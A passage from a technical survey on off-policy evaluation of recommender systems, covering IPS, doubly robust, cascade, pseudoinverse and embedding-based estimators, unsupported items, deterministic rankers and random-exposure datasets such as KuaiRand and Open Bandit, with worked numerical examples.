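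Clipping the weights can reverse a comparison between policies, as it did between rating models. Capping the weights at 5 in the example would lower the IPS estimate for always showing B to 4%, below the 5% for always showing A, so the evaluator would choose the worse policy.

Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, set weights above a limit to zero and calculate how much this could lower the estimate. Suppose the service has a third item, C, which the logging policy shows once in 1,000 impressions, and the target policy shows B 95% of the time and C 5%. Impressions of B have a weight of 9.5. The log contains only about ten impressions of C, each with a weight of 50. If the limit is 20, the estimate uses only B and comes to 7.6%. The weights now average 0.95 instead of 1, so 5% of the target policy's choices are missing. The click rate on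 those choices could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the true value must be between 7.6% and 12.6%.

This 5-point range is the uncertainty from unexplored choices, which Bottou and colleagues call the inner interval. Sampling noise, which they call the outer interval, adds about 1.7 points on either side. A log of a million impressions would reduce the noise to about 0.17 points but leave the 5-point range unchanged. Showing C more often would narrow the range, and so would prior knowledge. For example, if no item on the service ever gets a click rate above 20%, the range shrinks to 1 point.

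Bottou and colleagues warn against self-normalising when the log has such gaps. In this example, dividing 7.6% by 0.95 gives 8%, which amounts to assuming that C does as well as B.

They applied the method to advertising on the search engine Bing, where an ad needs a minimum score, called a reserve, to appear above the search results. For five weeks, Bing multiplied the reserves on some pages by a random number that averaged 1 and lay between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95% of cases. From 22 million pages, the researchers estimated what would have happened with higher or lower reserves. As a check, Bing lowered the reserves by about 18% on another set of pages over the same period. The number of ads above the results, the clicks and the revenue on those pages closely matched the estimates.

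The inner interval widened sharply for changes outside the range that the random multipliers had covered, because the effective sample size fell. After weighting, the data were equivalent to about 14 million pages for an 18% reduction but only about 106,000 for a 50% reduction.

Reweighting according to what users saw narrowed the inner interval. Many different multipliers lead to the same set of ads on the page, so an impression can count as evidence about any reserve that would have produced that page. The same applies to recommenders, since users respond to the items on the screen, not the scores behind them.

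The randomisation slightly increased the number of ads above the results, but clicks and revenue did not differ significantly from those on ordinary pages. Because Bing randomised individual page views, the experiment could not show how users or advertisers would react over time to a permanent change.

### Fitting a model of the outcome

The direct method avoids weights altogether. It fits a model $\hat q(x,a)$ that predicts the outcome of showing item $a$ in context $x$, and averages the predictions for the items that the target policy would choose:

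$$\hat V_{\text{DM}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_a \pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat q(x_i,a).$$

The direct method needs no logging probabilities and its estimates vary little from one log to another, but its error is the model's average error on the target policy's choices. The model is trained mostly on the logging policy's choices, which may be quite different. In the example, a model that ignored the item would predict 5.3% for everything, and a longer log would make that estimate more precise without correcting it.

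A model can predict clicks well and still be poor at choosing which item to recommend. *Offline Contextual Bandit with Counterfactual Sample Identification* (2025) points out that in online advertising, the probability of a click can vary a hundredfold with the user and the placement, but typically varies less than twofold between a good and an average recommendation. A model could therefore get most of its accuracy from features that don't help it choose between items.

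### Combining the model with the weights

The doubly robust estimator from the previous section also works for policies, with the weighted outcomes correcting the model's predictions:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat q(x_i,a)+w_i\big(r_i-\hat q(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

Suppose a crude model predicts a 6% click rate for both items. For the 1,000 impressions of B, it predicts 60 clicks, but the log contains 80. The correction is $10\times 20/10{,}000=2$ percentage points, which raises the estimate from 6% to 8%. Now suppose B's probability is wrongly logged as 0.2.

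| Estimator | Correct probability, 0.1 | Wrong probability, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct method | 6% | 6% |
| IPS | 8% | 4% |
| Doubly robust | 8% | 7% |

Dudík, Langford and Li (2011) prove in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* that the bias of the combined estimate is the average product of the model's error and the relative error in the probabilities, so the bias is zero if either error is zero. Here the model is 2 points too low and the relative error in the probabilities is $1-0.1/0.2=0.5$, so the estimate is 1 point too low.

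The combination may also reduce the variance, because the weights multiply only the part of the outcome that the model fails to predict. That part is large when clicks are rare, so the standard error in the example falls only from 0.89 to 0.86 points. Even a perfect model would not lower it much further.

Dudík and colleagues tested the estimators on nine classification data sets. For each example, they revealed the result of only one randomly chosen label, as in a service's logs, and used these results to estimate a classifier's error rate. The doubly robust estimate was clearly more accurate than IPS on four of the nine data sets and about as accurate on the others. For the data set with 26 classes, its typical error was 0.030, compared with 0.049 for IPS and 0.213 for the direct method. They also estimated the average number of visits to a web portal from a deliberately skewed sample of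 users, and the doubly robust method reduced the typical error by 13.6% on average.

They expected the method to become common practice, as did Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*. But neither experiment used a recommender's log.

### A check on a fashion site

Checking an estimator on real recommendations requires logs from at least two policies that ran at the same time, one to supply the estimate and the other the true value. *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (Saito, Matsutani and colleagues, 2020) provides such logs. For seven days in late November 2019, the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN ran two policies and assigned each impression to one of them at random. One policy chose items uniformly at random. The other, Bernoulli Thompson sampling, draws a plausible click rate for each item based on its past clicks and shows the three items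 with the highest draws. The data contain about 26 million rows, each with the probability that the item would appear in its position. The researchers calculated these probabilities afterwards by simulation, using the policy's exact parameters.

The site ran three campaigns, for all items, men's items and women's items. In the all-items campaign, users clicked on 0.35% of random recommendations and 0.50% of those from Thompson sampling. The researchers then estimated each policy's click rate from 300,000 impressions logged under the other policy, and repeated this on 200 resampled logs. The table gives the typical (root mean squared) error as a share of the true click rate. The last row shows a version of the doubly robust method that shrinks large weights.

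| Estimator | Random policy from Thompson log: all / men's / women's | Thompson policy from random log: all / men's / women's |
|---|---|---|
| IPS | 14% / 15% / 16% | 9% / 19% / 26% |
| SNIPS | 14% / 13% / 17% | 9% / 17% / 25% |
| Direct method | 29% / 15% / 17% | 30% / 26% / 9% |
| Doubly robust | 14% / 12% / 17% | 10% / 17% / 24% |
| Doubly robust, shrunken weights | 9% / 9% / 12% | 10% / 17% / 24% |

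An error of 10% is small enough to distinguish these two policies, whose click rates differ by 43% in the campaign for all items, but too large to distinguish two versions of a recommender whose click rates differ by 2%.

No estimator is best in every column. The direct method has the largest error in some campaigns and by far the smallest in another. Shrinking the weights helped a great deal with the Thompson log but not with the random one. The shrunken weight is

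$$\hat w=\frac{\lambda w}{w^2+\lambda},$$

where a small $\lambda$ brings the estimate close to the direct method and a large one close to the ordinary doubly robust method. With $\lambda=1{,}000$, a weight of 10 becomes 9.1 and a weight of 100 becomes 9.1 as well. Saito and colleagues used an automatic rule to choose $\lambda$ from the log. For the Thompson log in the campaign for all items, the rule chose 10,000, although 1,000 would have reduced the error by about a quarter.

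The best estimator also changed with the size of the log. With 10,000 impressions instead of 300,000, the direct method was the most accurate for men's and women's items when estimating the random policy's click rate. Its typical error for men's items was still about 60% of the true rate. At the Thompson policy's click rate, 10,000 impressions yield only about 67 clicks.

The quality of the outcome model mattered even more. In the campaign for all items, the doubly robust method had about the same error as IPS when its outcome model used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. With logistic regression, its error was more than four times as large, even though the logging probabilities were the same. Correct probabilities make the doubly robust estimate right on average, but they don't guarantee a small error on any one log.

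The data have limits for testing estimators. The analysis assumes that a click on one item does not depend on the two items shown beside it, neither policy adapts its choices to the individual user, and two policies are too few to test whether an estimator ranks many candidates correctly.

### Choosing an estimator, and choosing a policy

In recent work by Li, the typical relative error on data sets with a known true value was 2.9% for the direct method, 3.0% for the doubly robust method, 4.2% for SNIPS and 5.7% for IPS. When Li replaced the outcome model with a much cruder one on synthetic data, the direct method's error rose from 3.6% to 9.9%, the largest of any method, while the doubly robust method's error rose from 3.7% to 4.9%. Using estimated logging probabilities, which made IPS fail so often, hardly affected the doubly robust method. Li therefore recommends it as a default if either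 the outcome model or the logging probabilities are credible. The ZOZOTOWN result with logistic regression is a reason to compare it with SNIPS even then.

A simpler correction, $\beta$-IPS, replaces the outcome model with a constant $\beta$, which the evaluator chooses to minimise the variance. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) found that $\beta$-IPS had a lower mean squared error than the doubly robust method in all the paper's simulated settings, though SNIPS did about as well as $\beta$-IPS in some of them.

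An evaluator can also combine several estimators. In *Meta Off-Policy Estimation*, Jeunen (2025) takes a weighted average of SNIPS, $\beta$-IPS and the doubly robust estimate, with weights that sum to 1 and minimise the variance of the average, given the covariances of the estimates. On the ZOZOTOWN men's campaign, the resulting confidence interval was 47% as wide as the best single estimator's, which would need more than four times as much data to match it. The gains in the other campaigns were smaller. Including the direct method needs care, because a biased estimate with a small variance gets a large weight. In Jeunen's simulations, this made the combination overconfident at around a million impressions.

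A small effective sample size can warn that an IPS estimate is unreliable, but only in some comparisons. Li varied how closely the logging policy's choices matched the target's. In the conditions with the least random logging, the median effective sample size fell from 56% of the log to 19% as the two policies diverged, and the share of conditions in which IPS was off by more than 10% rose from 8% to 32%. On new simulated data, a rule based mainly on an effective sample size below 36% flagged about a fifth of the conditions. IPS failed in 52% of those and in 7% of the rest. But an evaluator usually has one log and several candidate policies, and in that setting the effective sample size was a poor guide to which estimate to trust. Its correlation with the error had the expected sign in only 58% of logs. When Li used a single average logging probability for everyone, the conditions with the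 largest effective sample size had the largest errors.

Picking the candidate with the highest estimate adds an upward bias. If 20 policies all have a true click rate of 8%, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.9 points, the highest estimate will be about 9.7% on average. Estimates from one log are usually correlated, which reduces the bias but does not remove it. The bias is worse if the candidate was trained on the same impressions used to score it. Li found that fitting only the outcome model on separate data did not help. Training the policy on one part of the log and evaluating it on another reduced the bias by 58% to 92%, although the estimate is then for a policy trained on less data.

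Chapagain's method for selecting among recommenders subtracts a penalty from each doubly robust estimate. The penalty is a constant $\lambda$ times the average squared weight, so it is largest for policies that rely on rarely shown items. In the two-item example, the average squared weight is 10 for always showing B and 1.1 for always showing A. With $\lambda=0.001$, B scores 7% and A 4.9%. With $\lambda=0.005$, B scores 3% and A 4.4%, so the method picks A, the worse item. Chapagain recommends trying a range of penalties and reporting the selected policy with its effective sample size, its largest weight and the share of its choices that the log does not cover.

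These estimators can compare policies on a given outcome, but they can't show which outcome a service should pursue. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) warns against ranking reward definitions, such as clicks and later purchases, by a single off-policy score. A policy trained for clicks may have a higher estimated value simply because clicks are more common than purchases.

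## Long lists, large catalogues and items the old system never showed

The replay test at Yahoo covered one highlighted article and a pool of about 20. A music service may instead show an ordered list of ten songs from 1,000 candidates. The number of possible lists is

$$1000\times 999\times\cdots\times 991\approx 10^{30}.$$

IPS can treat each list as a single item, but then a logged list counts only if the target policy might have shown exactly that list. If the logging policy picks uniformly at random from about $10^{30}$ possible lists and the target policy always shows each user one particular list, the chance of even one match in ten million logged impressions is about 1 in $10^{23}$. The estimate is therefore almost certainly zero, and would be far too large if a match did occur.

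Swaminathan, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2016), in *Off-policy evaluation for slate recommendation*, point out that no estimator can avoid this problem in the worst case, so any workable method must assume something about how a list leads to an outcome. Ignoring the order of the songs is not enough, because about $2.6\times 10^{23}$ sets of ten would remain. *Quotient DAGs for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) gives an exact way to calculate the probability of a set when a policy picks its items one by one. Each pick may depend on which items the policy has already chosen, but not on their order.

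### Assumptions about how users read a list

The simplest assumption is that a click depends only on the item and its position, whatever else is on the page. Each position then becomes a separate single-item problem. A click at position $k$ gets the weight $w_k$, the probability that the target policy puts that item there divided by the probability that the logging policy does.

The cascade assumption is weaker. Users read from top to bottom, so a click may depend on the items above it but not on those below. McInerney and colleagues introduced an estimator for this case in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Slate Recommendations with Sequential Reward Interactions* (2020). The weight of a click at position $k$ covers the first $k$ items:

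$$w_{1:k}=\frac{\pi(a_1,\dots,a_k\mid x)}{\pi_0(a_1,\dots,a_k\mid x)}.$$

The table shows how many of ten million random lists would match a fixed target list closely enough to count, on average.

| Assumption | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the whole list must match) | $10^{-23}$ | $10^{-23}$ | $10^{-23}$ | $10^{-23}$ |
| Cascade | 10,000 | 10 | 0.01 | $10^{-23}$ |
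| Item and position only | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Under the cascade assumption, random logging from 1,000 candidates gives usable data for at most two positions. The assumption helps more when the logging policy and the policy being evaluated often agree on the top items, or when the candidate pool is small.

Some services record only one outcome for the whole list, such as how long a user took to find a satisfactory result. For this case, Swaminathan and colleagues adapted the pseudoinverse estimator. It assumes that the outcome is a sum of contributions, one for each item in its position, which may differ freely from one context to another. The estimator recovers the contributions by linear regression. If the logging policy fills each of $\ell$ positions independently, the calculation reduces to multiplying the outcome of each list by

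$$\sum_{k=1}^{\ell} w_k-\ell+1.$$

With ten positions and 1,000 equally likely items in each, a logged list gets a weight of $-9$ if it matches a fixed target list in no position, 991 if it matches in one, and 1,991 if it matches in two. The amount of data needed grows with the number of positions times the number of items, here 10,000, rather than exponentially with list length. The logging policy must still have had some chance of showing every list that the target policy might show.

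### What a false assumption costs

Suppose a shop's page has two positions. The old policy puts shoes in the first position 90% of the time and jacket A 10%. Independently, it puts a hat or jacket B in the second, each half of the time. Per 100 lists that include them, jacket A gets 8 clicks, and the shoes and the hat get 6 each. Jacket B gets 10 when it appears below the shoes but only 2 below jacket A, because few people want to look at two jackets. The table gives each estimator's average estimate of clicks per 100 lists.

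| | Jacket A, then jacket B | Shoes, then hat |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 10 | 12 |
| Item and position only | 17.2 | 12 |
| Pseudoinverse | 13.6 | 12.4 |
| Cascade | 10 | 12 |
| Whole-list IPS | 10 | 12 |

Two of the estimators pick the wrong page because they credit jacket B with clicks it got below the shoes. The cascade estimator is correct in this example because each item affects only the clicks on items below it. It would fail if jacket B, visible on the same screen, also drew clicks away from jacket A. If A got 8 clicks above the hat but 4 above B, the page with two jackets would get 6 clicks, but the cascade estimate would be 8.

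*Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under the Cascade Behavior Model* (Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues, 2022) adds an outcome model to the cascade estimator. At each position, the model predicts the clicks from there to the end of the list, and the weights multiply only its errors. If the cascade assumption holds, the estimate is right on average even with a poor model. Its variance is lower than the original cascade estimator's if the model's predictions are off by less than 100%.

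They compared the estimators on simulated users with five items, lists of three to seven positions and up to 4,000 logged lists. When clicks depended on the whole list, whole-list IPS was the most accurate on large logs and the least accurate on small ones, where the new estimator did best. The item-and-position estimator was the most accurate when its own assumption held, but otherwise did badly on logs of every size. An evaluator with a small log may therefore do better with a cascade estimator even if users do not read strictly from top to bottom.

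Kiyohara and colleagues also ran two policies on an e-commerce platform, assigned users to them at random and used one policy's log to estimate the other's clicks. Their estimator's worst errors were less than half as large as those of the other estimators. But each log had only about 2,000 lists, and each of the six positions could show only one of two products, so there were only 64 possible lists.

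Swaminathan and colleagues tested the pseudoinverse estimator on a real search engine, using about 22,000 logged pages for 77 queries, each with five results from at most eight documents. They measured the time to the first satisfying click and a broader score of user satisfaction. Neither outcome is strictly a sum over positions, but the estimator still had a lower error than IPS throughout, and a lower error than a fitted outcome model once the log was of moderate size. To know the true answer, they let the target policy choose only lists that were in the log, so the test did not cover lists that the old system never showed. In a separate test on public search data, the estimator beat IPS in all 40 conditions, although it was biased for a measure in which a good result near the top makes those below it matter less.

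Users may also differ in how they read a list. *Adaptive Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior* (2026) points out that assuming everyone reads it the same way can bias the estimate, and proposes an estimator that adapts to these differences.

### Weighting features instead of items

A large catalogue causes trouble even with a single position. In simulations by Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, the mean squared error of IPS grew more than 300-fold when the catalogue grew from 10 to 5,000 items and the log stayed at 10,000 impressions. Their remedy, marginalised IPS (MIPS), weights each impression by the features of the item, such as its genre or price:

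$$\hat V_{\text{MIPS}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(e_i\mid x_i,\pi)}{p(e_i\mid x_i,\pi_0)}\,r_i.$$

Here $p(e\mid x,\pi)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ shows an item with features $e$ in context $x$, added up over all such items. The estimate is right on average under two conditions:

- Common support for features: the logging policy had some chance of showing every combination of features that the target policy might show.
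- No direct effect: once the context and the features are known, the identity of the item makes no difference to the outcome.

Suppose a station has two jazz songs and several rock songs. The old policy plays the first jazz song 10% of the time, never plays the second, and otherwise plays rock. The new policy always plays the second jazz song. The IPS estimate is zero because the log contains no impressions of that song. If genre is the only feature and listeners like each jazz song 8% of the time, both conditions hold. Weighting by genre then gives each jazz impression a weight of $1/0.1=10$, and the estimate is $10\times 0.1\times 8\%=8\%$, which is correct.

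If listeners actually like the second song only 3% of the time, the no-direct-effect condition fails and MIPS still returns 8%. If the old policy played no jazz, the common support condition fails and MIPS returns zero, as IPS does.

Between these extremes, MIPS accepts some bias in return for lower variance. If the old policy plays the first jazz song 9% of the time and the second 1%, with their rates still 8% and 3%, then on 10,000 impressions IPS gives an average estimate of 3% for the new policy's value, with a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. MIPS gives an average estimate of 7.5%, with a standard error of 0.9 points. Saito and Joachims show that this bias depends on how much outcomes differ among items with the same features, how poorly the features identify the item, and how different the two policies are.

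In simulations, the mean squared error of IPS was 1.4 times that of MIPS with 10 items and 12.4 times with 5,000. Violating the no-direct-effect condition sometimes made MIPS more accurate. With 20 features that fully determined the outcome, MIPS was most accurate when it used only 16, because the fall in variance outweighed the added bias. On the ZOZOTOWN data, with 240 items, MIPS did about as well as IPS when it used all the features, and it beat IPS in about 80% of resampled logs when an automatic rule chose which features to drop.

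Saito, Ren and Joachims showed in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Conjunct Effect Modeling* (2023) that very detailed features almost identify the item and bring back the variance of IPS, while dropping features can cause a large bias. *Doubly Robust Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation with Large Action Spaces* (2023) adds that the no-direct-effect condition usually fails in practice, because perfect features are hard to find. *Learning Action Embeddings for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) therefore takes features from the inner layers of a model trained to predict outcomes, and reports experiments in which these improved on predefined features. None of these methods can test the no-direct-effect condition for an item that the old system never showed.

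### Why IPS gives no credit for a missing item

Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, observe that a recommender with a large catalogue may give only a small percentage of its items any chance of being shown. Suppose that the old policy shows item A 80% of the time and item B 20%, and never shows item C. Their click rates are 5%, 8% and 10%. A new policy that shows C 60% of the time and B 40% has a true click rate of 9.2%. Only the impressions of B can contribute to the IPS estimate, which is $0.4\times 8\%=3.2\%$ on average and omits the 6 percentage points that come from clicks on C.

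IPS treats C as if its outcome were zero, so the direction of the error depends on how the evaluator codes the outcomes. A policy that always shows C has an estimated value of 0, which is the worst possible value if a click counts as 1 and no click as 0, but the best possible if a click counts as 0 and no click as $-1$. Sachdeva and colleagues found that shifting the outcomes in this way badly damaged policies trained with IPS.

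As in the earlier example with clipped weights, the gap lowers the average weight. B has a weight of 2 on 20% of impressions, so the average is 0.4 instead of 1. The shortfall of 0.6 means that 60% of choices have no support. On a small log, chance can also pull the average below 1, especially if the old policy showed some items very rarely.

Sachdeva and colleagues compare three responses, which they designed for training new policies but which also apply to evaluation.

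- Restrict the items. The service removes C from the new policy and scales up the rest. The estimate becomes 8%, which is correct, but for a policy that always shows B. The service must also calculate the old policy's probabilities each time it makes a recommendation, to know which items to exclude.
- Extrapolate the outcome. Assuming the worst for C gives 3.2%, a lower limit. A model that predicts a 7% click rate for C gives $3.2\%+0.6\times 7\%=7.4\%$. The doubly robust estimator fills the gap in the same way, and the log has no data on C to correct the prediction.
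- Restrict the policies. The evaluator sets a maximum share of unsupported choices, say 10%, and uses the average weight to reject any policy above it. The new policy in the example fails this test, although it is better than the old one.

Sachdeva and colleagues tested these responses on logs they made from image-classification and credit-card data, not from a recommender. Restricting the items did poorly, probably because it removed the best choices. Restricting the policies and using the doubly robust estimator both worked well, but the estimator got much worse when the outcome model lacked some of its input features. They recommend restricting the policies, particularly when the outcome model is doubtful.

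If someone wants to evaluate one particular policy, rejecting it leaves open how well it would perform. The remaining option is to collect new data with a system that has some chance of showing C. Douglas and colleagues note that such a log may need to cover many items, since the service's operators may not know in advance which policy they will want to evaluate.

### Rankers with no randomness

Many large services use deterministic rankers, which always show the same list in the same context. Choosing items at random from a huge catalogue is inefficient and risky, according to Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies*. When a deterministic ranker produces the log, every list other than the one shown has a probability of zero in that context, and each position has only one supported item. The list estimators above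 therefore cannot evaluate a ranker that often orders the items differently.

Tanaka and colleagues use the randomness that remains in users' clicks. A user may or may not click on the third item, even if the service always puts it third. Their estimator, click-based IPS, covers outcomes that follow a click, such as a purchase or minutes watched. It weights each outcome by the probability that the user would click on the item under the target policy, divided by the same probability under the logging policy.

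In their three-item example, the old ranker always shows items 1, 2 and 3 in that order, and users click on them with probabilities 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The new policy varies the order, which changes the click probabilities to 0.55, 0.39 and 0.48. Dividing the new probabilities by the old gives weights of about 0.69, 0.78 and 2.4, so a purchase of item 3 counts 2.4 times. Whole-list IPS could use only the 10% of cases in which the new policy keeps the old order.

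The estimate is right on average under two conditions. First, every item that users might click under the new policy must have had some chance of a click under the old one. Second, what a user does after a click must depend on the user and the item but not on the rest of the list. The second condition is more plausible than assuming that the clicks themselves are independent. A shopper may overlook the second of two jackets but, after clicking on it, probably judges it on its merits.

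A model has to estimate the click probabilities, and a deterministic log provides little information for estimating them because each context always appears with the same order. If the outcome is the click itself, multiplying the logged clicks by the ratio only returns the model's own prediction for the new policy, because those clicks occur at the old probability. The method is therefore useful only for outcomes after the click.

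In simulations with logs of 500 to 4,000 lists, click-based IPS had a lower error than whole-list IPS, the item-and-position estimator and the cascade estimator, even when outcomes after a click depended partly on the other items. The item-and-position estimator did equally well when the old ranker was random for most users. The simulations used six items for six positions, so every user saw every item.

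The researchers also checked how often each estimator identified the better of the old and new policies in 100 trials. Click-based IPS did best, and the three older estimators never did so when the old ranker was fully deterministic. But the new policy was better by design, so an estimator that overrated every new policy would have had a perfect score, while estimators that give no credit for unsupported choices will always rate the old policy higher.

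A second experiment used KuaiRec, a data set from the video app Kuaishou with nearly complete records of how a group of users responded to a set of videos. Tanaka and colleagues simulated the clicks and had both policies show each user six of ten videos, with no randomness. The old policy therefore gave the other four no chance of a click from that user. This noticeably biased click-based IPS, though it was still more accurate than the other estimators.

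### Retrieval stages that decide what can be shown

Even a ranker with plenty of randomness can choose only from the candidates that the retrieval stage passes on. Chapagain designed the penalised selection rule described earlier, which subtracts a multiple of the average squared weight from each estimate, for services that choose between several retrieval methods. If $g$ is the retrieval method and $a$ the item that the ranker finally shows, the weight has a factor for each stage:

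$$w=\frac{\pi(g\mid x)\,\pi(a\mid x,g)}{\pi_0(g\mid x)\,\pi_0(a\mid x,g)}.$$

Suppose the old system uses a retrieval method for obscure films 5% of the time, and its ranker then shows a certain film 10% of the time. If a new system always uses this method and shows this film, each logged showing by the same route gets a weight of $1/(0.05\times 0.1)=200$. If the old system never used the method, this route to the film has no support.

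Scoring the retrieval stage separately can also lead to the wrong choice, because a method with high recall on held-out clicks may leave out the item that the ranker would have used best. Chapagain proves that the resulting loss can be as large as the whole range of the outcome. In a small simulation, a rule that scored retrieval on its own achieved a value of 0.21, while rules that considered both stages achieved the best possible value, 0.85.

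In four harder sets of simulations, the policies selected with the penalty had an average true value of 0.715, compared with 0.718 for the policies with the highest doubly robust estimates. The penalty also reduced the average squared weight from 31.3 to 26.8, which made the estimates more dependable.

The gap was much wider in a test built from MovieLens ratings. Because MovieLens does not record impressions, Chapagain simulated a logging policy with four retrieval methods, which favoured popular films, films in genres the user liked, films that similar users liked, and obscure films. A rating of 4 or 5 counted as a success.

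| Selection rule | Doubly robust estimate | Average squared weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest doubly robust estimate | 0.888 | 658,000,000 | 352 |
| With the penalty | 0.831 | 39.6 | 213 |

About 65% of the choices of the policy with the higher estimate had no support. To avoid dividing by zero, the calculation replaced their logging probability with one in a billion, which is why the average squared weight is so large ($0.65/10^{-9}=6.5\times 10^{8}$). That average depends on the replacement value, so the 65% is more informative. For those choices, the estimate of 0.888 relies entirely on the outcome model. The effective sample size, however, made the unsupported policy look more reliable, because it uses only the weights of logged impressions, and an item that the old system never showed has none.

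Since the data contain no true values, the test cannot show which policy would have done better with users. Any positive penalty was enough to reject the unsupported policy, and larger penalties led to much the same choice, so the penalty acted more like a check for missing support than a gradual trade-off. Chapagain's method also covers only one recommended item at a time. A service that retrieves candidates and then shows a list of ten would need one of the assumptions about lists as well.

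## Test data from random or complete exposure

Weighting cannot show how users would respond to items that a log does not cover. Researchers can instead collect new feedback for testing, either on items chosen at random for each user or on every item in a fixed set.

### Random videos in a live feed

The people who rated random songs for Yahoo! R3 and random coats for Coat knew they were taking part in a study. Gao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *KuaiRand*, describe a way to collect random exposure data from people who are using a service as usual. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app with more than 300 million daily users, did this between 22 April and 8 May 2022:

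1. It drew up a pool of 7,583 videos, leaving out advertisements and other spam, and selected more than 200,000 users at random.
2. Each time the recommender produced a list for one of these users, a lottery with a fixed probability decided whether to change it.
3. If so, the system picked one video in the list at random and replaced it with a uniform draw from the pool.
4. It recorded 12 kinds of response, such as clicks, likes and viewing time.

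The published data contain 1,186,059 insertions for 27,285 users, or about 43 each, compared with ten random songs per user in Yahoo! R3. Unlike the Open Bandit Dataset, they identify individual users, so researchers can train a model on a user's ordinary history and test it on that user's randomly inserted videos. Every video in the pool had the same chance of insertion, so researchers can average over the insertions without weighting them.

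That average covers a small set of videos and users. The pool holds about 0.02% of the 32 million videos from which the same users' ordinary recommendations came. Gao and colleagues also dropped users with fewer than ten insertions, which left at most 14% of those selected. Each list had the same chance of a change, so this filter mostly removed people who asked for few lists, and the remaining sample leans towards heavy users. Kuaishou has not published the lottery's probability, so nobody can combine the random and ordinary impressions by weighting them.

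### What insertions cost, and how they correct a log

*An Unbiased Data Collection and Content Exploitation/Exploration Strategy for Personalization* (2016) points out that a random item from a large pool is very unlikely to be relevant to the user. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Category Means Move*, measured the effect on viewing on Kuaishou by comparing random insertions with ordinary recommendations for the same 12,472 users and the same 5,486 videos. On average, users watched 34% of a video's length when the recommender chose it and 13% when it was inserted at random.

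If replacing a video with a random one has that effect, a service that did so for one video in 100 would lower its average watch ratio by about 0.6%. In the Netflix experiment described earlier, the company's newer algorithms raised viewing time by 0.37%. The 0.6% estimate is rough, because the ordinary and random impressions came at different moments and in unknown positions on the screen. Still, a loss of about that size helps explain why, according to *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), services usually collect uniform data from only a very small share of traffic, which makes test scores based on the data noisy.

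Zhang and colleagues mainly studied how far an ordinary log misrepresents average engagement by video category, which companies use to decide what to buy or promote. Across 38 categories, the average watch ratios in the ordinary and random logs differed by 0.19 on average, which is more than the average watch ratio in the random log. Most of this was a general overestimate, and removing the overall difference in level reduced the average error to 0.05. The order of the categories in the ordinary log was roughly right for watch ratio, with a rank correlation of 0.78, but much less so for clicks, at 0.44.

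They attribute about 73% of the gap to differences within the same video, and the rest to some videos in a category appearing more often than others in the ordinary log. A video probably does better in the ordinary log partly because the recommender shows it to people who are likely to enjoy it, but differences in time and position could also contribute.

A short period of random insertions can correct for much of this. Subtracting each category's gap, measured from 22 to 30 April, from its ordinary average for 1 to 8 May reduced the average error from 0.185 to 0.025. Subtracting one common gap from all categories left an error of 0.053. Gaps can drift, and this test covered a single week on one app. The test also covered only category averages, so it does not show that the same correction would rank competing recommenders correctly.

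### Choosing what to randomise

A service that can set the probability of showing each item need not show items uniformly at random. Douglas and colleagues ask which logging policy gives the most precise IPS estimate of a target policy. Their answer is a policy that balances covering the items the target policy might show with favouring items that have high click rates, because a click on a rarely logged item gets a large weight and can shift the estimate sharply.

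If $q(x,a)$ is the click rate of item $a$ in context $x$, each item adds an amount proportional to $\pi(a\mid x)^2 q(x,a)/\pi_0(a\mid x)$ to the variance. Minimising the total gives

$$\pi_0(a\mid x)\propto \pi(a\mid x)\sqrt{q(x,a)}.$$

The example has two items, with click rates of 90% and 10%. The table shows what this rule implies for two target policies.

| | Target shows the better item 90% of the time | Target shows the better item 10% of the time |
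|---|---|---|
| Value of the target policy | 82% | 18% |
| Best share of the log for the better item | 96% | 25% |
| Impressions needed with the best log | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Impressions needed when running the target itself | 1,320 | 1,320 |
| Impressions needed with a uniform log | 7,060 | 1,320 |

The best log needs fewer impressions than a live run of the target policy to reach the same precision. Users would also click on more of the items, 87% and 30% in the two cases instead of 82% and 18%. To evaluate several policies from one log, the service can replace $\pi$ in the formula with the root mean square of their probabilities.

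However, the service must know the click rates in advance. Douglas and colleagues prove that uniform logging is the safest choice when the service knows neither the click rates nor the target policy. Their rule can do worse than running the target policy when its click-rate predictions are noisy, so they recommend pulling each prediction towards the average for its context.

They also simulated a simpler scheme that draws uniformly from the $k$ items with the highest predicted click rates. The catalogue had 100,000 items, and the target policy spread its choices over 200 of them. The best $k$ was 181 for a log of 1,000 impressions and 249 for one of 100,000. Such a log gives precise estimates because it leaves out more than 99% of the catalogue, but it has no data on the excluded items, which a later policy might pick.

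*Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines* (2014) describes a compromise of this kind, which a search engine used in late 2013. The engine always kept its top candidate and included each of the others at random, with a lower probability the further its score was below the top score. In one week, a small share of users generated about 15 million impressions with known probabilities.

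### A matrix with almost no gaps

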